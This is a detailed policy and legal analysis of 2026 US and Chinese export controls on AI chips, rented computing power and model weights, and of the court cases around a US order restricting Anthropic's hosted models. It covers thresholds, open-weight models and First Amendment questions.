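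Like the San Francisco Declaration, the rule uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI. A footnote cites Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which requires the term. Outside government, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, but in the rule an "SI semiconductor" is just an AI chip. The new name doesn't change which chips BIS controls.

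Under the new section 744.24, a license is needed to export advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data center in any foreign country if the exporter knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS decides applications case by case.

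The rule makes it hard for an exporter to claim it did not know what its customer does. The exporter must obtain the data center's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them. If the data center will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes the exporter knows about a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

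The control also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data center in Johor buys chips for Malaysian banks and later rents them to a company in Shenzhen, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, and the owner or operator needs a license. "Commercial recommender systems", which rank products or posts for users, are exempt. A Chinese retailer could rent chips solely to run a recommender system, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS, but not to run a system that writes product descriptions.

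The rule separately requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the end customer is, because BIS thinks those countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before BIS filed the rule.

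### The threshold in chips

The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of a chip's speed. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. A chip's TPP is twice the maximum number of these steps it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips concerned.

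An Nvidia H100 working on 8-bit numbers can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second, counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation. Its TPP is therefore:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Dividing the threshold by that figure gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data center can thus provide 757 H100s to Chinese companies without reaching the threshold, and the 758th takes the total to 12,000,656. News reports round the number of chips to 750. National Law Review made the same calculation for other hardware.

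| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack with 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". The Diffusion rule would have let an exporter send each customer chips totaling 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. The two limits are not exactly comparable, because the Diffusion rule's applied to annual shipments to each customer, while the new one applies to the total computing power a data center provides to all covered companies.

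The threshold is also low compared with the needs of a frontier laboratory. At their 8-bit maximum, 758 H100s perform about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. They would take more than two years to reach the 10²⁶ operations that once brought a model under ECCN 4E091, and longer in practice, because no cluster runs at its maximum all the time. But they could train a smaller model, further train an existing one, or run a model for many customers.

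A low threshold makes sense if BIS expects companies to split their rentals. The threshold applies to the combined total across "linked data centers", which are separate sites that their operators have networked to work as one system. A Chinese company could stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, but if it then connected the providers' sites for a single training run, they would presumably count as linked.

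BIS now also says that the October 2023 rule always covered some rentals. On its reading, chips were "for" a Chinese company if that company was the data center's exclusive or primary remote user, meaning that it used more than half of the total computing power. This test has no minimum size. The cases below assume that all the chips are H100s and that the data centers are not linked to others.

| Data center | Chips rented to Chinese companies | Their aggregate TPP | License needed? |
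|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 chips in Malaysia | 700, to one company | 11,082,400 | Not under either test |
| 5,000 chips in Malaysia | 500 to one company and 300 to another | 12,665,600 | Yes, over the new threshold |
| 500 chips in Malaysia | 300, to one company | 4,749,600 | Yes, on BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, because the company uses 60% |
| 5,000 chips in Virginia | 5,000, to one company | 79,160,000 | Not under either test, because nobody has exported the chips |

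These answers concern the rental. Any new shipment of chips to Malaysia would need a license anyway unless the American-company exemption applied.

BIS controls chips when they leave the country or change hands abroad, so the rule does not by its terms cover computing power rented from a facility in the United States, as National Law Review points out. A Chinese company could in principle rent as many chips in Virginia as providers would rent to it. American investigators can at least search a data center in Virginia, but its computing power is just as useful to the customer as computing power abroad.

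### Models for Chinese customers

The rule affects models as well as chips. A data center with no Chinese customers could still be working for a Chinese company indirectly, so BIS explains in the rule's introduction that "for an entity" includes some arrangements made through an intermediary. The passage, which Holland & Knight quote, covers a data center whose customer is from outside the listed countries but is training or helping to train models for a company from one of them, or "providing SI models to a D:5 company". Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also reads the rule as requiring a license in these cases.

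If a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a model under contract for a company in Beijing, the Beijing company gets what it would have got by renting the chips itself.

"Providing" a model is much less clear. It could mean only handing over the weights, or it could also include letting a Chinese company use a hosted model. On the broader reading, a French laboratory that runs its model on a large cluster in Norway might bring the cluster under the rule by selling subscriptions in Shanghai. The passage could even cover a laboratory that rents chips to train an open-weight model, since anyone, including Chinese companies, can download it. Neither law firm suggests that BIS intends this, but the operator of a data center in Norway will probably ask customers about anything the rule might cover.

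On the broader reading, BIS would have a published control on some hosted models for the first time, with a threshold and a list of countries. The control would be narrower than the June letter in both respects, and it would not cover the models that caused the June dispute if their developer ran them only on servers in the United States.

### A service or an export?

BIS calls the data-center control "a logical extension of existing controls", but several law firms see it as a break with the past. WilmerHale describes the November rule as a significant exception to BIS's widely cited advice that renting out computing power is a service, not an export. The firm adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed a new law to control remote access, and then issued the rule although the bill had not passed.

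The rule's defenders have a good argument when chips are about to leave the United States. BIS can block the export of a chip to a missile factory without claiming that missile-making is an export, and it can block the export of one to a data center that serves Chinese companies on the same principle. The regulations also give some support to the change-of-use provision, because they already treat a change of end use abroad as an in-country transfer.

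The answer is weaker for data centers that were already renting chips to Chinese companies before the rule. If they carry on as before, no chip crosses a border and the chips' use doesn't change. Yet the rule gives those above the threshold 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition they would be breaking without a license. The threat may work anyway, because a data center that cannot buy the next generation of chips will soon lose its customers.

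BIS's account of the 2023 rule is the most disputed part. BIS says that companies that broke the rule, as BIS now interprets it, should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review mocks the idea that a ban was in force for three years without anyone noticing. BIS could reply that "for an entity" was always broad enough to cover a data center's main customer. That is a fair reading, but it is hard to reconcile with BIS's advice that renting out computing power was not covered by the regulations at all.

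If courts accept the change-of-use argument, officials could also try it on model weights. For example, if an American laboratory kept a copy of its model in Sydney to serve Australian customers and then started serving customers in Vietnam from the same machines, Commerce could argue that this was an in-country transfer because the end use of the weights had changed within Australia. Commerce would still need a control that applied to the weights, such as a letter. The argument would not work for a copy in Virginia, because an in-country transfer can only happen abroad.

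### Weights that anyone can download

These controls give BIS little power over a model whose developer has published the weights. The EAR exclude most published technology and software, and even if BIS repealed that exclusion, a practical problem would remain. As Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's Proposals for Regulating Open AI Models* explains, a developer cannot recall a downloaded file, limit how often its new owner runs it, or restore safeguards that the owner has removed. By contrast, Anthropic could shut off every Fable 5 user in an evening and bring the model back 19 days later with a better classifier.

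The strongest recent example is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot announced the model on July 16, 2026, and published its weights on July 27. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) reports that, by independent measures, the model is within one generation of the American frontier. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, had released GLM-5.2 in June under a license that lets anyone copy and change it. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that US government testers at CAISI judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model from about six months earlier. It also reports that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, and that about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, are built on Qwen.

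Just Security's *Blanket Bans Software Exports Not Solution AI Arms Race* argues that export controls on open models would be porous and would mainly disrupt innovation and reduce American influence. It recommends assessing each model's risks and choosing a suitable way to release it. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* counters that a safety review is ineffective unless the government can restrict models that fail it. It acknowledges the common view that a ban is unenforceable because copies spread around the world in minutes and only law-abiding American companies would obey.

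These positions are closer than they look, because assessing a model before release only helps if someone can then stop or limit the release. That power matters more for some models than for others. Mishcon de Reya, citing work by Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that regulators should judge a model by how close it is to the frontier in dangerous abilities, rather than by openness alone. For example, a published model whose hacking abilities are two years behind the frontier adds little to what attackers already have.

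### Where control is still possible

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish the weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Khawam worked on export controls as a State Department lawyer. Some of the possible chokepoints can achieve much more than others.

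The best time to act is before publication, when the developer has the only copies. American officials can then talk to an American laboratory or send it a letter. But a laboratory that intended to publish could argue that the EAR's exclusion leaves BIS with nothing to license. It might also have a constitutional argument. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they are.

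After a model's weights are published, the government could still press the websites that distribute them and the cloud companies that run models for customers. Many users would give up if a model were removed from Hugging Face and the big American clouds, because most businesses don't want to run their own servers. But a determined attacker would get a copy from someone who already had one, or use a host in another country.

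Controlling chips is a better way to limit who can train a model than who can run one. The November threshold amounts to about 95 servers with eight H100s each. One such server has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, enough to hold a model with 500 gigabytes of weights. Regulators enforcing export controls on data centers will not find one server among the millions in use. Training a new frontier model takes thousands of chips for months, which is much harder to hide. If the reports Cantwell cited are right that Alibaba trained models in overseas data centers, the November rule could slow the development of future versions of Qwen, but it can't affect the versions people have already downloaded.

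The government can also act against the developer. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* in July that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List to protect American investment in frontier models. A listing would cut a company off from American chips and software, but it would not by itself stop Americans from downloading the company's model, because the Entity List restricts what people send to a company, not what they get from it.

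Only the Chinese government has clear authority over the developer of a Chinese model before the weights are public. Uren reported that Beijing was considering its own export restrictions, which might cover open-weight models.

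## China's controls on exporting its own models

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48 on October 16, 2026, a month before BIS filed its rule on rented chips. One part of the announcement is a draft that would ban or restrict the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, including the weights of the largest Chinese models. The ministries took comments on the draft until November 15. The other part took effect immediately and requires anyone who exports one of the 40 technologies to register the export with the Commerce Ministry first.

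### The catalogue

The draft would add the 40 technologies to China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. The catalogue bans the export of some technologies and restricts a much longer list of others, according to CSET, a Georgetown research center. Other laws, not the catalogue, describe how officials review applications to export restricted technologies. The catalogue falls under China's foreign trade law and is separate from the country's controls on dual-use items, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

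Beijing has used the catalogue in a dispute with Washington before. In 2020 Washington threatened to shut TikTok out of the United States unless an American buyer bought its operations there. China then added algorithms to the catalogue (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). This gave Beijing a say in any sale that included the app's recommendation algorithm. In December 2023 the two ministries replaced the 2020 revision with a complete new catalogue. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls the catalogue "a toolbox of weaponizable dependencies", and more recent additions have mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, where China dominates world production.

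### What brings a model's weights under control

Of the 23 AI entries, six are bans and 17 are restrictions, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (JT&N) in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）：同一AI模型，四种出海四种结论* (2026). One restriction covers the "core technology" of large models. This means the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training a model better or running it faster. A developer would need a license to export any of these if the model meets one of three tests:

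- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights.
- It ranks in the global top 10 at the time of export. The ranking can come from a major Chinese or foreign testing organization or a large industrial platform, and can concern overall performance, specialized abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or something else.

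Separate entries in the draft depend on a model's training data. The draft would ban exports of models that provide services after training on China's "core data", whose leak could do especially serious harm to the country. It would restrict exports of models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category. JT&N points out that this could apply to a model's weights even if the data never leaves China. A model would be exempt from the restriction if the important data is lawfully public. It would also be exempt if the developer takes the necessary security measures and the important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total, does not substantially improve core research abilities in its field, and does not reappear in the model's answers. A model exempt from this restriction could still need a license because of its size.

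The Straits Times says the parameter test applies to models trained on important data, but Akin and JT&N treat size and data as separate grounds for control.

BIS used the same figure, 10²⁶ operations, in its deleted entry for model weights. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached that figure by October 20, and the largest had used about a fifth as much. The parameter test covers more models because many Chinese laboratories, short of computing power, build "mixture of experts" models, which use only a small part of their weights for each piece of text.

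A recent Chinese model shows how far apart the two measures can be. unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) reports that China Telecom's open-weight Xing4.1-Preview has 285 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. To reach the threshold, China Telecom would have to train the model on:

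10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 17 billion) ≈ 980 trillion tokens

That is far more text than developers normally use. Xing4.1-Preview also has well under 2 trillion parameters, so only a top-10 ranking or its training data would subject its weights to export controls.

The ranking test is the hardest to apply because the draft does not name a ranking body and existing leaderboards often disagree. A model that could be exported without a license in March could need one in April because more people had started using it.

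### Kimi K3 and the act of publishing

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, so its weights would meet the size test. But the draft excludes AI technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Moonshot published the weights in July, so anyone could go on copying them. Moonshot would still need a license to send a foreign partner source code or checkpoints that it has kept private.

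The public-domain exclusion would not cover a successor of the same size until its weights were public. In its answers to reporters on October 16, the Commerce Ministry listed open-sourcing among the technology exports that would qualify for "automatic licensing" or similar measures. Publishing controlled weights would therefore count as an export, but the ministry promises to approve it almost as soon as the developer reports it.

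Nobody yet knows how automatic the license would be. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that China has no established procedure for automatic technology licenses. Automatic licenses for imported goods usually take ten working days, which would be a minor delay for a laboratory. But Colville also notes that the ministry severely disrupted the supply of rare earths in 2025 by issuing ordinary licenses slowly.

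The ministry's answers and JT&N's analysis give different results for the same restricted model depending on how its developer supplies it.

| How the developer supplies a new restricted model | Is it an export under the draft? | License |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers use it through an app, a website or their own software while it runs in China | No | None |
| A lightweight version runs on the customer's own device | No, but the ministry has not defined "lightweight" | None |
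| The developer copies the weights to its own cloud abroad | Yes | Possibly automatic |
| The developer gives the weights to one foreign customer | Yes | Ordinary |
| The developer publishes the weights | Yes | Automatic, if the ministry keeps its promise |

A bank in Jakarta that wanted a private copy of an unpublished model would thus face a harder procedure than the developer would face to release the same model to everyone. It also matters who owns the cloud that hosts a model. Z.ai offers models through Amazon Web Services, a third-party cloud, so a future restricted model might need an ordinary license to appear there unless Z.ai published the weights first.

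The controls could also cover software other than models. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system for running models more efficiently. Colville argues that DeepInfer might count as controlled "inference acceleration" because it supports DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then the most used model on OpenRouter. None of DeepSeek's models has 2 trillion parameters, so the argument depends on whether officials accept OpenRouter's usage figures as a top-10 ranking.

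### The duty to register

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, an exporter must register before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, or letting a foreign party take control of the technology's owner. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The requirement also covers exports under way but unfinished on October 16. The exporter reports the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value, according to 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The exporter must decide for itself whether its technology is on the list.

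The registration requirement lets officials see who is exporting what before they settle the final rules. Registration is not a license, and the draft's bans do not yet apply. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a requirement.

The rule on foreign control follows a dispute over Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. The Commerce Ministry had also asked leading companies how to keep the West from acquiring China's top start-ups, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Once the catalogue is final, Beijing could use export controls against a similar deal.

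None of the named cases mentions publishing weights, but the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may include open-sourcing. Early practice supports that reading. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a state broadcaster's social media account as reporting that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing by October 22. If the report is accurate, registration delayed them by less than a week.

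### After the comment period

The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. Two days after comments closed, Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* still described a draft. It reported that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their newest models, and that Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights.

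These changes fit the draft, which would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code that can attack sensitive systems. But the companies had other reasons to be careful. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* reports that Alibaba had already kept a top model closed by April, apparently for business reasons. Open releases also continued. On November 29, unwire.hk reported on Xing4.1-Preview, whose weights are on Hugging Face.

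### Security, retaliation or bargaining

The Commerce Ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no country. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the stated purpose is to keep dangerous technology from "non-state actors or malicious entities" and to keep AI under human control. This explains the ban on malicious-code technology better than it explains the size and ranking tests, since a model can be among the world's ten most efficient to train and still be useless to a hacker. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards its models' hacking abilities as "strategic assets". On that view, the state wants to keep an advantage as well as prevent misuse.

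An article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*, presented the draft as retaliation for American chip controls but quoted no official who said so. Such retaliation would do little immediate harm, because Americans could still use restricted Chinese models online and download those already published.

Others think Beijing wants something to bargain with. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, writes that Beijing is not shutting off the outflow of models but "is making clear that it can". The TikTok episode supports this reading, and so does the timing, a month before a planned meeting between President Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The proposed AI controls are also less strict than those on solar technology, which suggests that officials want to keep models flowing for now. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *China Proposes Expanded Export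 Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*, finds the solar controls the strictest of the three sectors, with no automatic licenses and some factory equipment covered.

Beijing has also objected to American efforts to organize the AI field. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning was asked on November 16 whether the San Francisco Declaration could affect the Shenzhen meeting. She said that AI should benefit all humanity, VOA reported, and that China opposed dividing countries by ideology and forming closed, exclusive groupings. Yet the Commerce Ministry has promised to ease technology exports for some joint projects among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the organization's founding agreement in Shanghai in July. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* warns that an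 institution that can spread a resource can also ration it.

### Beijing's draft and Washington's letter

Chinese laboratories can read the proposed thresholds and comment on them, whereas Anthropic learned of the American restriction on its models from a private letter on the day it took effect. But the top-10 test leaves Chinese officials wide discretion, and the registration duty began without a comment period. The United States also had a published threshold until BIS deleted it in November.

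The two governments also restrict different things. Lutnick's June letter cut off foreigners' access to hosted models, based on a disputed reading of "export". The Chinese ministry considers whether restricted technology is transferred out of China, and says that using a restricted model online does not count as such a transfer. Its position is close to BIS's old advice on cloud computing.

Beijing would have clearer power than Washington over open release. The Chinese draft would require permission to publish, whereas an American laboratory could rely on the EAR's exclusion for published technology.

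The Chinese scheme places much less emphasis on foreign staff than the American one does. Under the American deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology to a French engineer in San Francisco can require a license. The Chinese ministry's test is whether technology crosses the border, so the same engineer reading model weights in Beijing would not obviously be receiving an export, but a Chinese citizen who opened them at the company's Singapore office might be. The rules could become stricter if China treated models as dual-use items. An early draft of its separate Export Control Law covered Chinese citizens and companies that supplied controlled items to foreign citizens or companies, regardless of location.

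### A buyer in a third country

A bank in Jakarta that wants AI to write software and answer customers can rent an American model, rent a Chinese one, or download a Chinese model's weights and run them itself.

| What the bank uses | Who can cut it off | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted American model | The developer, or Washington by a letter to the developer | At any time, possibly within hours |
| Hosted Chinese model | The developer, or Beijing under some other rule, since the draft exempts this use | At any time |
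| Chinese weights on an American cloud | The cloud company, possibly under pressure from Washington | At any time, but the bank can move a published model elsewhere |
| Chinese weights the bank has downloaded | Nobody, remotely | Beijing can stop only later versions, before publication |

National Law Review argues that American restrictions take effect quickly but end slowly or through litigation. The June order is a partial exception because it ended after 18 days without a court ruling, but that is still too long for a bank to be unable to serve its customers.

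Downloading the model removes this risk for the version the bank already has. It also protects the bank's data, because what its staff type can stay on its own machines. This can also matter legally, because a foreign company that pastes US-controlled technical data into a model hosted in China may be sending that data to China, which the EAR can treat as a reexport.

The drawback is the cost of running a large model. Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, so if each takes one byte of memory, the weights alone need over 2,000 gigabytes. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes, so the bank would need at least four servers. The United States also has some power over the bank's access to this hardware, because BIS's November rule generally requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia.

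The bank would depend on Beijing mostly for upgrades. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the same uncertainty for Indian businesses that build on DeepSeek and Qwen. Japan is exposed as well, because Rakuten AI 3.0, which the government helped to fund, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Beijing could decide whether Rakuten gets DeepSeek's next model, though it cannot take V3 back.

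An older model may be good enough for customer service, so the bank could reasonably choose a downloaded Chinese model for that. If it wants the strongest American model for writing software, it can keep a downloaded model installed and tested as a backup. It should save the weights now, because a developer can take down its official download page.

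## Courts, Congress and the question of who may decide

A bank in Jakarta can keep a backup model in case the US government cuts off the one it rents, but only American institutions can limit the government's power to do that. None had stopped the June order by the time Commerce withdrew it. One customer had sued, but no judge had ruled. Members of Congress had asked questions, and the other departments that review export licenses had not reviewed the order.

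### The customer that sued

Anthropic never challenged the export order in court. It was already suing in California and Washington over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label, but it negotiated with Commerce. On the day a customer sued, Anthropic pointed reporters to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to settle the matter, CNA reported.

The customer was Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It sued the federal government in Washington on June 23. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that some of Legion's developers are Canadians working from Canada. This helped Legion's case because a plaintiff must show that the action it challenges caused its injury. The letter itself barred Legion's Canadian developers, whereas a business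 with only American staff lost Fable 5 because Anthropic chose to shut the model off for everyone.

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and said the order exceeded three statutes: ECRA, the sanctions law IEEPA, and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Legion also argued that cloud access is not a "release" and that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which IEEPA protects. Lutnick had not relied on IEEPA, so Legion may have been trying to prevent the government from using it as a fallback.

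Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would block the order during the case. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. On July 7 Sawicki (2026) reported that Legion had dropped its claims.

Legion might have been able to continue its lawsuit. Federal courts decide only live disputes, but they make exceptions when a defendant voluntarily stops the challenged conduct and could resume it. Lutnick had said Commerce could reimpose the controls. However, Legion's developers had Fable 5 back, so the company had little reason to keep paying for the case.

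A court would have struggled to rule in time anyway. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic sued in California on March 9 and won a preliminary injunction 17 days later. Even at that fast pace, Legion would not have had a ruling until July 10, ten days after the order ended.

### What ECRA leaves for a judge

Someone harmed by a federal agency's decision can usually ask a court to set it aside under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The court checks whether the agency followed the law and the required procedures, and whether it gave a reasonable explanation based on evidence.

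In section 4821 of title 50, Congress exempted functions exercised under ECRA from the APA's rules on public comment and hearings, and from its chapter on judicial review. Legion's APA claim would therefore probably have failed, however good its arguments about the word "export".

A plaintiff can still bring two kinds of claim: that an order violates the Constitution, or that officials acted "ultra vires", meaning beyond any power the statute gave them. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) heard an ultra vires claim under an earlier export law with a similar exemption and ruled against Commerce. Such wins are rare. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared ultra vires claims to a Hail Mary pass, because an ordinary misreading of a statute is not enough to win.

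That standard would have hurt Legion's main argument. Whether a chat session is an export looks like an ordinary dispute about interpretation, even if Commerce has the weaker case. The argument that Commerce skipped the process for identifying "emerging technologies" is more promising, because the statute makes that process a condition of the power. But Legion would also have had to defeat Lutnick's other ground, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

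A company could also ignore the letter and defend itself when the government tried to punish it. Few executives would try this, because a willful violation of ECRA can bring up to 20 years in prison. The EAR also allow an appeal within BIS, but the under secretary who runs the agency decides it. In June that was Kessler, whose superior had signed the letter.

### Two courts on the Pentagon's label

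The supply chain cases show how judges weighed national security claims against Anthropic in 2026, though they do not interpret export control law. The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its models, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late February and early March, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, so two courts heard the dispute. A judge in California ruled for Anthropic on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it, two to one, on September 25.

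| Question | Judge in California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Could Anthropic interfere with the Pentagon's models? | No, it cannot reach a deployed model, and the Pentagon tests new ones | Yes, through the training of each new version |
| Did it deserve a hearing before the Pentagon acted? | Yes, because officials showed no urgency | No, the need for speed allowed a hearing afterwards |
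| Did officials punish it for its public statements? | Yes | No, they acted because it refused a contract term |

The California judge compared the government's stated reasons with its conduct and concluded that officials did not really fear sabotage by Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, which Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum's main claim was that Anthropic could disable or alter its software during a military operation. Government lawyers dropped that claim in court and cited a lack of "trust" instead. Days before the label, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its models as essential to national security. Right after it, Michael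 told the company that a deal was "very close".

The D.C. Circuit majority was much more deferential. The Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but said that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant to cover deceptive sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same threat.

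The majority had "no quarrel" with the California judge's reading of the other statute, which defines a supply chain risk more narrowly. That difference in wording less easily explains why the courts disagreed over speech and fair procedure. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

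Anyone challenging a future Commerce letter in Washington, as Legion did, would have to argue under D.C. Circuit precedent. They would also lack some of the arguments that won in California, where several of Anthropic's claims relied on the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic's one ultra vires claim, which challenged President Trump's order that all agencies stop using its products, failed.

But a challenger could point out that the government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. The June order concerned private sales, not military purchases. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label in April, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military gets technology during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) shows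 that the judges were the same three who split in September.

Another D.C. Circuit decision, from August 2026, may help developers more. It concerned Hesai, which the Pentagon had put on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The court held that officials must notify a company, disclose their unclassified evidence and let it respond before they act, unless they have a specific reason for urgency. Commerce did none of this on June 12. It would have argued that a working jailbreak was urgent. It could also have argued that Hesai had these rights because it received a damaging public label and also lost eligibility for contracts, whereas an is-informed letter is private and imposes only a license requirement.

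Rozenshtein, Dean Ball, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Cato Institute, who all commented on the June order, had already filed or joined briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit case.

### Is a model speech?

Constitutional claims survive ECRA's exemption, so the First Amendment matters more here than in most disputes about regulation. The main precedent, which also concerns export controls, began in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. The State Department refused him the permission he needed to share the source code and a paper describing the algorithm. According to an article in Lawfare, a district court held that both were speech and that requiring a license to publish them was therefore an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken.

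*Bernstein* is weaker authority than its fame suggests. A panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed with the district court in 1999, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government then loosened its encryption rules, and the full court never ruled.

The reasoning is also hard to extend to model weights. Programmers explain ideas to one another in source code, but nobody learns a developer's ideas by reading a model's weights. Even so, *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

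The June order affected people who never saw the weights, so for them the question is whether a model's answers are speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that they are, because otherwise the government could dictate what a model may or must say. It criticizes one of the first judges to consider the issue, who was not persuaded that "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. Peter Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) compares answers to things that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers, which the government may regulate more easily than speech itself.

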